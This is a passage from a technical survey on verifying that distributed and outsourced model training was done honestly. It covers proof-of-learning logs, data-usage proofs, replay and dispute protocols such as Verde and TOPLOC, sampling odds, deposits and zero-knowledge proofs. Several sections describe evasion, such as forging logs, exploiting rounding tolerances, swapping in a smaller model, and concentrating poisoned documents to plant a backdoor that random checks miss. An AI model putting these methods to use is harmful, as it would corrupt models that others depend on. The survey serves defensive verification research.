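More recent work differs mainly in how much replay it keeps. *PoLO* (2025) uses none. The trainer embeds a watermark, a hidden and recognisable pattern, in the model during each stage and derives each watermark from the previous stage. The verifier looks for the watermark and tests the model's accuracy. Attacks on replay don't apply to this method, but the watermarks don't show that the model learned from the agreed data. *SciCheck* (2026) runs low-compute statistical tests on snapshots of a run, for example to find stretches copied from earlier in the log. Since a forger can disguise the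 copies, it also spot-checks committed checkpoints.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also addresses how to choose segments. It covers fine-tuning by an outside provider using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The provider commits to its records before the auditor chooses which steps to check. The auditor then picks some steps at random from those with unusual changes in loss or weights, and others from the whole run, so a provider can't be sure of avoiding detection by producing normal-looking records.

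The benefit of guided selection depends on the kind of cheating, so an auditor who doesn't know which kind to expect can't tell in advance whether it will help. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the group of unusual steps contained 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, Xia and colleagues compared audits designed to have at least a 90 per cent chance of selecting a false step. Guided selection took 49 and 67 per cent less time than purely random selection in two learning-rate tests, but 38 per cent more in a test with skipped updates.

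Xia and colleagues also replayed 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and got exactly the same numbers each time. Where this is possible, the verifier can reject any mismatch. Exact replay will be harder in a run with many kinds of hardware. *OVIG* (2026), which replays training between committed states, still allows for small differences between the results of honest machines.

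### Proofs of training data

Proof-of-learning was meant to ensure that faking a log takes at least as much computation as training. That is reasonable in an ownership dispute, but a developer hiding illegal data might be willing to do a second training run to cover it up. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. It requires that no prover be able to pass off a false dataset as the real one with any feasible amount of computation.

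They keep the checkpoints and occasional replays, and add the random seed derived from the dataset's hash. The seed also stops an attacker from designing examples that push the weights in a chosen direction, because nobody can predict what the weights will be when the model reaches those examples.

To decide where to replay, Choi and colleagues measure how well a checkpoint W remembers a document d:

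M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

M usually jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document, then slowly declines. Invented checkpoints lack this jump. If the log joins two different runs, the later model will show no memory of the earlier data.

The size of the jumps gives an upper limit on how much data the prover skipped. Suppose the verifier samples 1,000 documents from a segment, and 30 of them have jumps small enough to fall in the lowest tenth for unseen documents. If the prover had skipped the whole segment, about 100 would have jumps that small. The skipped share is therefore at most about 30/100, or 30 per cent. In experiments with GPT-2, the verifier could use this estimate to tell honest segments from segments missing only 5 per cent of their data. The verifier sampled 1 per cent of the data, and the new tests added 1.3 per cent to the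 run's computation, not counting replays.

The memory tests don't detect undeclared data. Adding text to one segment did make the weights move unusually far, so Choi and colleagues could tell which segment to replay. But a prover could hide this by leaving out as much declared text as it adds. The tests for missing text might still detect the omission, although they warn that combined attacks could undermine defences that work separately. The memory effect was stronger in larger models, up to the 1 billion parameters Choi and colleagues tested, but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, which is also the best time to plant a backdoor.

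### Proving that data were not used

Suppose a hospital wants proof that a shared medical model never trained on a certain patient's record. A valid log that doesn't list the record isn't enough, because different data can produce the same weights. If one example would change a weight by 1 and another would change it by 5, the average change is 3. Two other examples with changes of 2 and 4 have the same average, so the training step is identical.

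Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, studied this problem for unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, and a developer might claim to have complied. They showed that the developer could leave the model untouched and present a log in which other examples replaced the person's data and each step still matched within the tolerance. They concluded that neither the final weights nor a plausible log can prove unlearning, so an auditor has to verify which procedure the developer ran.

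A developer could also use a log of this kind to deny having trained on a particular item. In a membership inference attack, an outsider studies a model's behaviour to work out whether the item was in its training data. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, tested whether a developer could answer a correct accusation with a valid log that omitted the item. They produced such logs for at least 98.8 per cent of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8 per cent of those in CIFAR-10.

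They failed with images unlike the rest of the dataset, because no other images had a similar effect on the weights. If the same holds for text, a developer could easily deny training on a routine blood test but would find it harder to deny training on the record of a very rare disease.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) disputes how serious the threat is. It found that a verifier can detect the substitutes used in current attacks because they do not reproduce the original gradients closely enough. Exact substitutes may exist in theory, but ones made up of permissible examples are harder to find. A substitution may therefore pass a check with a loose tolerance but fail one that allows only for real numerical noise. *zkUnlearner* (2025) defends cryptographic proofs of unlearning against two known forms of substitution.

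Even if substitution were impossible, the log would have to be complete to show that a record was never used. The prover would have to commit to the full dataset in advance, start from untrained weights and account for every update. Choi and colleagues' seed covers the commitment and the starting weights, but their replays check only a sample of the updates.

Liu and Sharma's chained records cover every update, and a verifier with access to the training data can use them to check that a particular passage was absent. The batch hashes prevent anyone from substituting different data later. The fingerprints are projections of the weights onto a smaller set of numbers, so a secret change must either show up in them or affect many weights. A change that affects many weights is easier for a replay to catch. However, hashes can only match exact text, so a search for a patient's record would miss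 a paraphrase or translation. In a shared run, the check would also depend on every participant's records being complete.

### Joining the logs of many participants

Jia and colleagues' rule for existing models could extend proof-of-learning to a shared run. Under this rule, a proof that starts from trained weights must refer to an earlier proof that ends with those weights. Each participant could therefore log only its own segment, provided that the segment starts from a checkpoint the others have already committed to.

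A replay needs more than the model's weights. Xia and colleagues warn that training can take a different course if the log leaves out the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random-number generator, or the run's position in the data and the learning-rate schedule. With SparseLoCo, the log must also include each participant's buffer of unsent changes. Most of this state differs between participants, and each participant has the only copy of its own.

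Suppose a round has 20 participants and settings like those of *Covenant-72B* (72 billion weights and 30 local steps). Eighteen participants finish on time, one leaves after 11 steps and one delivers its update late. A log for replaying the whole round could contain the following.

| Time | Recorded by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Coordinator | Hash of the shared weights θ(t−1), software version, learning rates, data and random seed for each of the 20 participants |
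| Start | Each participant | Hash of its private state, type of hardware |
| During training | Each participant | Hashes of its batches, in order |
| End | Each participant | Number of steps completed, hashes of its message and new private state, signature |
| End | Coordinator | The 18 messages that counted, any departures or late arrivals, hash of the new shared weights θ(t) |

Anyone can check the coordinator's part by downloading the 18 messages and recomputing

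θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α (1/18) Σ_r s_r(t)

where s_r(t) is the message from participant r. Once all the hashes are public, the verifier chooses a participant at random and asks for its private state. It checks that this state matches the one with which the participant ended the previous round, then replays the 30 steps.

The participant's final local weights need not be stored separately. By the SparseLoCo formulas, they are

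θ_r(t) = θ(t−1) − s_r(t) − e_r(t) + β e_r(t−1)

where e_r is the unsent buffer. The verifier should compare these weights, not the messages. SparseLoCo sends only the largest changes, so a tiny numerical difference can decide which of two nearly equal changes goes into the message. An honest replay might therefore produce a different message from almost identical weights.

If every participant reports 30 batches, the hashes take up about 21 kilobytes per round. The private states are far larger. With an optimiser that keeps two running averages per weight, each participant has 576 GB of averages and a 288 GB buffer at 32 bits per number. Storing these for all 20 participants would take 17 TB per round, or about 1.2 PB a day with 21-minute rounds. A practical system would probably have to decide straight after each round whom to check, so that everyone else could delete their old states.

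Verification is harder when participants leave. The participant who left after 11 steps sent nothing that counted, so the log should mark all 30 of its assigned batches as unused. Otherwise the organisers might claim training that never reached the model. The changes left in its buffer from earlier rounds are lost too. A newcomer is easier to handle because anyone can confirm that its buffer and running averages start at zero. A dishonest participant could also leave on learning that the verifier has chosen it. The organisers would need a rule for this, such as keeping the participant's deposit, but it might penalise someone whose internet connection had failed.

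If the coordinator includes the late update in the next round, the log must record that the participant started from θ(t−1). Otherwise, a verifier might replay the work from θ(t), get a different result, and accuse an honest participant of cheating.

Long chains also make false alarms likely. If an honest segment passes 99.99 per cent of the time, all 20,000 segments in 1,000 rounds have only about a 14 per cent chance of passing. A failed replay should therefore lead to another check before anyone rejects the run. One false segment can also affect every later checkpoint. The later segments still replay perfectly because each starts from the weights it was given, so checking only the final rounds reveals nothing about earlier ones.

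Under pipeline parallelism, the log would have to contain even more. A participant that holds only a few layers can't reproduce the activations and gradients it received from its neighbours. Either it would have to save these for every batch and its neighbours would have to commit to the same values, or the verifier would have to replay all the stages together.

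## Repeating the computation and settling disputes

Proof-of-learning needs a tolerance only because honest participants' machines produce slightly different results from the same computation, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. Several newer methods try to remove these differences, while others measure them and keep the tolerance as narrow as possible.

### Why honest machines get different results

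A computer stores a floating-point number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Let a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1. Then

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503. But this format can only represent numbers of that size in steps of 32, so the computer rounds the sum back to −65,504.

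A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and a graphics processor divides these additions among many threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that processors with different numbers of computing units divide the work differently, and that memory delays can also change the order of the additions. *DiFR* (2025) notes that when a server generates text, the order may also depend on how many requests it handles at once.

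Suitable software can remove this variation on a single type of processor, but it does not make different types produce the same results. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia processor, with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Each type reproduced its own results exactly, but the models from different types diverged more as training went on. An open run usually includes many types of processor, so its verifiers can't avoid this problem.

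### How Verde settles a dispute

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation, an older method, to machine learning. A client gives the same job to two or more trainers, with the same starting weights, data and settings. If the trainers return the same result, the client accepts it. If not, a referee, who can be the client, finds out who is wrong while doing very little computing.

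Suppose two trainers disagree about the result of 8,000 training steps. Each has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps and sends the referee the hashes of all 20. The referee finds the last hash on which they agree. Both trainers then repeat the next 400 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and the referee compares hashes again. Finally, they repeat the 20 steps after the last matching hash, saving a checkpoint at every step, and the referee finds the first step on which they disagree. Each trainer has repeated 420 steps, or about 5 per cent of the job. Hashing every step from the beginning would avoid the repetition, but hashing the weights and optimiser state of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 seconds each time.

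One training step still consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications. Each trainer therefore lists all the operations in the disputed step, with hashes of the numbers that went into and came out of each. The referee looks for the first entry that differs, and what happens next depends on the difference:

- If the trainers name different operations, the referee checks which one belongs to the agreed model.
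- If their inputs differ, the referee traces the input back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which both agreed. Only one trainer's hash will match.
- If only their outputs differ, the referee asks for the inputs and repeats that single operation.

Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes the referee about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

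The method works only if honest trainers get identical bits. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library called RepOps, which fixes the order of additions. In a matrix multiplication, every entry of the result is a separate sum of products. RepOps lets the processor work on many entries at once but always adds the products for each entry in the same order. This leaves some of the processor's capacity unused, especially with small matrices.

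The table shows the measured slowdown compared with ordinary software, and the total computing when two trainers do the same job.

| Job | Processor | Time relative to ordinary software | Total for two trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model | A100 (40 GB) | 1.7 times | 3.3 times |
| Training the same model | T4 (16 GB) | 4.7 times | 9.5 times |
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100 (40 GB) | 4.1 times | 8.2 times |
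| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | A100 (80 GB) | 2.3 times | 4.5 times |

The total computation is at least double that of ordinary training, because at least two trainers do all the work. In these tests it stayed below ten times, whereas Arun and colleagues put the overhead of cryptographic proofs at 10,000 times or more. However, they compared RepOps with ordinary software that also used 32-bit numbers. Large models usually train with 16-bit numbers, which is much faster, so the slowdown from RepOps is probably greater in practice.

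RepOps also works only when each trainer uses a single processor. Covenant-72B required each participant to have at least eight. Extending RepOps to such machines would also require fixing the order in which processors combine their results, which Arun and colleagues leave to future work.

### One honest trainer

Verde guarantees the right result if at least one trainer is honest, however many are dishonest. This is a much weaker requirement than the honest majority that robust aggregation needs. But if all the trainers are dishonest, the client accepts a wrong result, and if they all report the same one, there is no dispute to investigate.

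If one owner controls 30 per cent of the identifiers in an open network and the client picks two at random, the owner gets both copies of the job about 9 per cent of the time. Using four trainers reduces the chance that the owner gets every copy to 0.8 per cent, but doubles the computing again.

Two trainers may also fail together without colluding. Arun and colleagues mention the risk that both trainers rent machines in the same data centre. The referee needs access to the training data as well, which would be a serious obstacle if the data were patient records.

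### Auditing only when someone objects

Optimistic verification avoids the need for a second trainer by accepting a result unless somebody challenges it. In Srivastava and colleagues' proposed scheme, a suspicious client asks an auditor to repeat the training. If the auditor gets a different model, the auditor and trainer compare hashes of their checkpoints to find where they diverged. The auditor can then show this evidence to a judge who can repeat only a small part of the run.

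To get identical results on different processors, the trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Rounding removes most of the small differences between machines, but a few values lie so close to a boundary that two machines round them in opposite directions. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, one machine's 2.4999 would become 2 and another's 2.5001 would become 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

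Srivastava and colleagues used this method to reproduce two models exactly on all three types of processor. The models were an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, although the trainer had logged millions of values.

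The log for GPT-2 took up 18 MB per step, compared with 2.78 GB for saving the model's state. This advantage depends on the very small batches of 512 tokens, because the log grows with the number of tokens. At the batch size of 491,520 tokens that Choi and colleagues used for a similar model, the log would take up about 17 GB per step. Arun and colleagues also object that the differences are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits, and that the method is unsuited to training in lower precision.

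A dishonest trainer could choose the logged directions to suit itself. With 21 corrections in a step, this would let it pick from about 2 million slightly different results, all of which the auditor would accept. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, since the resulting models differ from each other much less than models trained on the same data in a different order. They leave open what a determined attacker could achieve.

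A more basic weakness is that an audit happens only if somebody becomes suspicious. A trainer that skips work may deliver a noticeably worse model, but a well-made backdoor gives the client no reason to call an auditor.

Badash and colleagues' method does not slow down the trainer. They worked out how the matrix units in several Nvidia processors order and round their additions, then wrote a program that imitates those units on an ordinary CPU. In every test, the program exactly reproduced the processors' results for multiplying 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The auditor has to know which processor the trainer used. CPUs are far too slow to repeat a large model's training, but a referee who has to repeat only one operation could use the program.

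### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows results to differ up to a separate limit for each operation in the model. To set these limits, the developers ran sample inputs on four types of processor, recorded how much the results of each operation differed, and multiplied the largest differences by three. A provider's result becomes final unless a challenger finds a difference above the limit. If one does, the two sides narrow the dispute to one operation, much as in Verde.

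The challenger can settle the dispute over that operation using a mathematical limit on rounding errors, which requires trusting nobody. But for large language models, this limit is 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured differences. If the result falls within it, a committee repeats the operation and votes using a tighter limit based on those measurements. Most of the committee's members must be honest.

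Yao and colleagues tested both limits on an 8-billion-parameter model. The attackers knew the limits and added small errors throughout the model to change the next word. No attempts succeeded under the measured limits, even when the researchers loosened them threefold, but up to 2.4 per cent succeeded under the mathematical limit. There were no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, and the necessary software settings slowed the model by 0.3 per cent.

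These tests covered using finished models, not training them. During training, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so an attacker could push the weights slightly in the same direction thousands of times while staying within the limit at every step. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a design for private training on protected hardware, addresses this by keeping a separate total of the deviations its tolerance allows and certifying the model only if that total stays within a limit.

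The tolerance also has to suit the hardware. In *SciCheck*, the verifier first trains its own model, repeats parts of that run, and sets the tolerance somewhat above the largest error it finds. This is more defensible than guessing, but a prover with different equipment may have larger errors even if it trained honestly.

### TOPLOC in INTELLECT-2

In INTELLECT-2, where outside participants only generated text, the validators had to check that each participant had used the right model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the fingerprinting method the validators used.

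A language model generates text one token at a time, running all its layers for each token. After every 32 tokens, the participant takes the activations from the last layer, picks the 128 largest values and encodes them and their positions in a 258-byte fingerprint. Large values are the best choice because rounding affects them least. The validator then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model. Because the validator already has all the tokens, it can process them together, which makes checking up to 100 times faster than generating.

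The validator compares its own 128 values with those in the fingerprint. Each value is a floating-point number, with an exponent that gives its rough size and a mantissa that gives its digits. The check fails if more than 38 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

Ong and colleagues tested models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and reported no false alarms and no missed cheating. When they changed only the processor or the software for one part of the model, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, and using a different model changed at least 125.

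These results are less conclusive than they look. Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after examining the same measurements of honest differences, which partly explains the absence of false alarms. Each set-up covered 1,200 answers, from 400 prompts on each of three models. Even if the thresholds had been fixed in advance, finding no false alarms in 1,200 answers would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.25 per cent. INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 answers per round, so at that rate a validator checking all of them would wrongly reject about ten. Rounding differences also grow somewhat as an answer gets longer, and the test answers were only 512 tokens long, whereas INTELLECT-2 allowed up to 32,000.

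Badash and colleagues criticise this kind of check because nobody has shown that the thresholds hold against someone who deliberately exploits them. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss slight changes to a prompt or a little extra fine-tuning, and may not reliably detect a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers when the hardware varies. A participant could therefore try to introduce unwanted behaviour by using a slightly altered copy of the model.

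TOPLOC also can't detect which model wrote the text. A participant can have a small model write an answer, run the large model over it once, and submit a genuine fingerprint. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also check the probability that the large model gives each token. Text written by the large model contains mostly high-probability tokens, while text from a smaller model also contains a cluster of tokens with probabilities near zero. They give no error rate for this check.

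Other checks in INTELLECT-2 prevented simpler kinds of cheating:

- A random seed determined which problems each participant received, so nobody could pick the easy ones.
- An answer had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 10 per cent. This discouraged participants from cutting answers short to save work.
- Reported rewards had to lie within fixed bounds.

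The last check would not detect a participant who reported a reward of 1 for a wrong answer. To catch this, the validator would have to score the answer again.

Creating the fingerprints slowed participants by only about 1 per cent. Validators checked a random sample of the submissions, usually within a minute. If a submission failed, the system rejected it, penalised the participant and expelled them from the run.

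### How many random checks are enough

Suppose a fraction c of the steps in a long run is false, and a verifier repeats k steps chosen at random. Each check misses the false steps with probability 1 − c, so the chance of finding at least one is

p = 1 − (1 − c)^k

| Share of false steps | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Chance with 3,000 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
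| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | About 30,000 |

The number of random checks needed to catch a false step depends on the share of steps that are false, not on the length of the run. Random checks are therefore very efficient against a participant who skips much of the work in a long run, but poor at finding a few false steps. If only two of 18,000 steps are false, the verifier has to repeat about 14,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

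The formula assumes that the prover can't predict which steps the verifier will check. *SciCheck* draws these steps only after the prover has committed to its record. The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false step, but a check with a loose tolerance can miss one.

Liu and Sharma repeated 1 per cent of the updates in their experiments and measured detection rates that almost exactly matched the theory. They report near-certain detection of data changes large enough for effective poisoning, but their simulated attackers spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes them easier to detect. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If an attacker secretly adds each one to a different update, repeating 1 per cent of the updates has a 92 per cent chance of exposing the attack. If the attacker puts 25 documents into each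 of ten updates, the chance falls to 10 per cent. The backdoor might be weaker when the documents are so concentrated, but a verifier shouldn't rely on that.

### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit can make up for a low chance of detection, at least against people who cheat for money. Suppose a cheater gains g if nobody notices and loses a deposit S if caught, which happens with probability p. The average profit from cheating is

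(1 − p)g − pS

This is negative if

S > g(1 − p)/p

For a gain of $1,000, the deposit has to exceed $53 if the chance of detection is 95 per cent, but about $32,300 if it is 3 per cent.

The deposit can be much smaller for idle participants, because skipping less work saves less money. If the whole job costs G, skipping a fraction c saves cG. Putting this into the inequality shows that a deposit of G/k is enough for every value of c. For a $1,000 job with 300 checks, the deposit is $3.33. A participant who skips 0.01 per cent of the steps will probably escape detection but saves only 10 cents.

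A saboteur's gain doesn't shrink in this way. If a competitor would gain $1 million from a backdoor that takes only 0.01 per cent of the steps, deterring that competitor with 300 checks would require a deposit of over $32 million. A deposit that large would keep out honest participants, and the organisers don't know how much a saboteur stands to gain. In an open run, someone who loses a deposit can also return under another name and try again.

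False alarms push the deposit up further. Yao and colleagues assume that a cheater keeps the savings even when caught, and that an honest participant loses the deposit with probability f. Honesty then pays only if

S > g/(p − f)

If the chance of catching cheating (p) is 5 per cent and the chance of wrongly flagging honest work (f) is 1 per cent, the deposit has to be more than 25 times the gain from cheating. If honest work is flagged as often as cheating, no deposit will deter cheating.

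Yao and colleagues also consider participants who manipulate results deliberately. They conclude that such attacks are unprofitable, because an effective one would take far more computing than the payment for the job covers. But this comparison leaves out anything the attacker might earn elsewhere from a manipulated model.

### What an exact match proves

If a verifier repeats every step and gets identical bits, this proves only that the specified code produced the result from the specified inputs. The code may still contain errors. In trial runs for INTELLECT-2, a feature meant to speed up training made the model collapse, probably because of a single faulty piece of generated code. Repeating the run exactly with the same software would have reproduced the collapse.

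*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) uses competing parties to check the quality of a model instead of its computation. Two provers, at least one of them honest, argue over which of two models makes fewer errors. The verifier can choose a model almost as good as the better one after looking up a single correct answer itself. In general, however, the provers may need computing that grows exponentially with input length. The method also compares average errors, so a backdoor with a rare trigger would barely affect the outcome.

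Exact recomputation doesn't help with poisoned data either. If the agreed medical texts already contain 250 poisoned documents, two honest trainers will produce the same backdoored model, so Verde's referee will have no dispute to settle.

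## Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

Repeating a computation takes a second machine, and whoever operates it needs the weights and the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both requirements. The participant who did the training produces a short mathematical proof that the result is correct, and the verifier can check it without seeing the data. Attested hardware uses a protected processor that signs a statement about the program it is running. Proofs require trust only in mathematics and software but take an enormous amount of computing. Attestation takes far less, but the verifier has to trust a chip that may be in the attacker's possession.

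### Turning a training step into equations

The prover first writes the training step as equations between whole numbers. Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts y as w · x and learns at a rate of 1/2. One training step consists of four equations:

p = w · x (the prediction)

e = p − y (the error)

g = e · x (the gradient)

2w′ = 2w − g (the update)

If w = 3, x = 2 and y = 5, the prediction is 6, the error is 1, the gradient is 2 and the new weight is 2. If a prover claims any other new weight from the same starting values, at least one equation fails. Cryptographers call the equations constraints, and they call the numbers that satisfy them, including all the intermediate results, the witness. The prover publishes commitments to the data and weights, then proves that it knows a witness consistent with those commitments, without revealing the witness.

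Cryptographic proofs usually work with integers modulo a large prime, so that results wrap around instead of growing without limit. Weights are fractions, so most systems scale and round them to integers. The proof then covers this integer calculation, not the floating-point calculation that processors normally do in training. A participant who trains in the usual way and then proves the integer version has proved a slightly different run from the one they carried out.

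Language models also use functions such as exponentials, which would take a great many equations to express. The prover instead uses a public table of each function's inputs and outputs, and proves that every input-output pair in its calculation appears in the table.

### Checking a long sum in a few rounds

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum. A method called the sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check such a sum without adding up the terms. Suppose the terms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the prover claims that they add up to 10. The terms are the values of

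f(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b

when a and b are each 0 or 1. The prover adds up the two values of b and sends the result, 3 + 4a. The verifier checks that this gives 10 in total for a = 0 and a = 1 (3 + 7). It then picks a random number for a, say 5, which gives 23. The prover sends f(5, b) = 11 + b, and the verifier checks that 11 + 12 = 23. Finally, the verifier picks a random b, say 7, and asks for the single value f(5, 7) = 18. The prover has to show that this value agrees with its earlier commitment to the terms.

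A prover who falsely claims a total of 11 has to send a different line from the correct one in the first round. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless the verifier picks that point, the prover has to defend another false value in the next round, and finally one that contradicts its commitment. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses numbers modulo a prime of about 2^254, which makes it practically impossible for a false claim to pass by chance.

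Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The verifier does very little work, but the prover has to process all the terms.

### Why proving is so slow

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons why proving takes so much longer than computing. AI processors are designed for 8- or 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, and multiplying two of these takes many ordinary operations. The witness is also far larger than the model because it contains every activation, gradient and table lookup. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 TB of memory in total, and fits on an 80 GB processor only because the program handles one layer at a time. The prover also has to commit to all these numbers. Committing and proving took 463 seconds on a powerful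 server for a single list of 268 million numbers.

The measured slowdown depends on the baseline. Liao and colleagues' system proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which changes only a small set of added weights. Its published proving times are about a thousand times as long as the training step. Xia and colleagues tested the same system on a 7-billion-parameter model and found a slowdown of 5,000 to 11,100 times. But their baseline looks too fast, because it implies that an ordinary step on 2,048 tokens takes 0.023 seconds, while an Nvidia A100 would need about 0.18 seconds for the arithmetic even at its peak speed. The baseline may cover only part of the model.

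Faster hardware has sped up whole proofs less than it has sped up individual operations. Xia and colleagues describe a design that made sumchecks eight times as fast but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, because committing to the numbers became the bottleneck. Their four changes to another proof program reduced its proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

### One proof for many steps

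Recursive proofs spare the verifier from checking thousands of separate proofs, one for every training step. Checking a proof is a short computation, so the prover can write it as constraints too. The proof for the second step then shows both that the second step is correct and that the proof for the first step passes the check. The third proof covers the second in the same way. The verifier checks only the last proof, which stays the same size however long the run is.

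Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) used this method in Kaizen, a system described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Later papers cite about 15 minutes, probably from a revised version. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applies recursion to a recurrent network, an older kind of text model, and takes 70 seconds per step for 12 million parameters.

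An earlier system, *zkDL* (2023), took less than a second per step for a network of similar size. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes VFT, a system that combines the proofs of 10,000 LoRA steps into one.

| System | What it proved | Proving time per step | Size of proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | Training of a network with 10 million parameters | Under 1 s | – | – |
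| Kaizen (2024) | Training of an image classifier with 10 million parameters | 22 min | 1.36 MB | 0.10 s |
| SUMMER (2025) | Training of a recurrent network with 12 million parameters | 70 s | 165 KB | 0.02 s |
| zkLoRA (2025) | Single LoRA steps on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 s, plus 156 to 554 s for commitments | 136 to 233 MB (commitments only) | 1.9 to 3.7 s |
| VFT (2025) | LoRA steps on 2,048 tokens each | 17 to 31 s | 2.6 MB for 10,000 steps | 0.13 s for 10,000 steps |

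The times are not directly comparable because the systems used different networks, batches and hardware. Verification times also vary between tests. Xia and colleagues measured verification times of 12 to 47 seconds for Liao and colleagues' system on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The short combined proofs do not reduce the prover's work. VFT takes 17 seconds to prove each step, so proving 10,000 steps takes about 47 hours.

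The largest model in the table has 13 billion parameters, but the proof covered one fine-tuning step on a single text. LoRA also makes proving easier than it would be for full training, where all the weights change at every step. With LoRA, the original weights never change, so the prover needs to commit to them only once. Xia and colleagues found that the part of the proof concerning these weights took about 11.5 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, whether the text was 64 or 2,048 tokens long.

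### What a proof of Covenant-72B would take

A rough estimate can start from Xia and colleagues' largest measurement: 327 seconds on one A100 to prove a LoRA step on 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. Assume that

- proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters and tokens
- full training takes no longer to prove than LoRA
- the commitments take no time

Proving the training of a model with 72 billion parameters would then take about 0.88 seconds per token on an A100. A participant in Covenant-72B trained on about 12 million tokens in a 20-minute round, and proving that work would take one A100 about 120 days. Proving the whole run of 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 31,000 years. The training itself would take about 100 years on the same A100 at half its peak speed, so the proof would need roughly 300 times as much computing as the run.

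The assumptions about LoRA and commitments make this estimate too low. The assumption about parameters may make it too high, since proving took only 29 per cent longer for the 13-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter one. Other estimates are much higher. Arun and colleagues give 10,000 times or more, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives about 500,000 times. But even 300 times would be far too much for participants who train for payment.

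Some researchers prove a property of the finished model instead of proving every training step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every backward pass for a language model, so they prove how well a committed model performs on text that an auditor chooses. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove that the model is close to the best possible one. This makes sense where training has a single best solution, but training a large language model has none. Neither approach can show which data the participants used.

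### Proving only a sample

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to drastically reduce the work of proving. The trainer computes in floating point as usual but commits to six blocks of intermediate results per layer at every step. An auditor later picks a step and some random entries. The trainer repeats the step on its own processors, then proves that the chosen entries follow from the committed inputs and match the committed results.

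The proof covers only a small sample, but it covers the floating-point calculation that actually took place. Its constraints describe how a processor rounds each number, and one multiplication and addition takes about 90 of them.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Most of the added cost comes from the software settings needed to make results exactly repeatable. The combined proof would be about 200 KB. Nobody has built the system yet, and the researchers expect a working prototype to take about three years.

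As with other random checks, small changes can go undetected. If the auditor checks 4,605 entries and 0.01 per cent of all entries are false, the chance of finding a false one is only 37 per cent, even if the auditor has picked the right step.

The proofs can also include a running total of compute:

F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max

F_step is the compute used in step t, and F_max is a limit that the trainer commits to in advance. The prover cannot produce a valid proof for a step that exceeds this limit. In a shared run, the coordinator could add up all participants' compute totals after each round. This would show whether the declared run stayed below a legal threshold, but not whether a participant did other training elsewhere.

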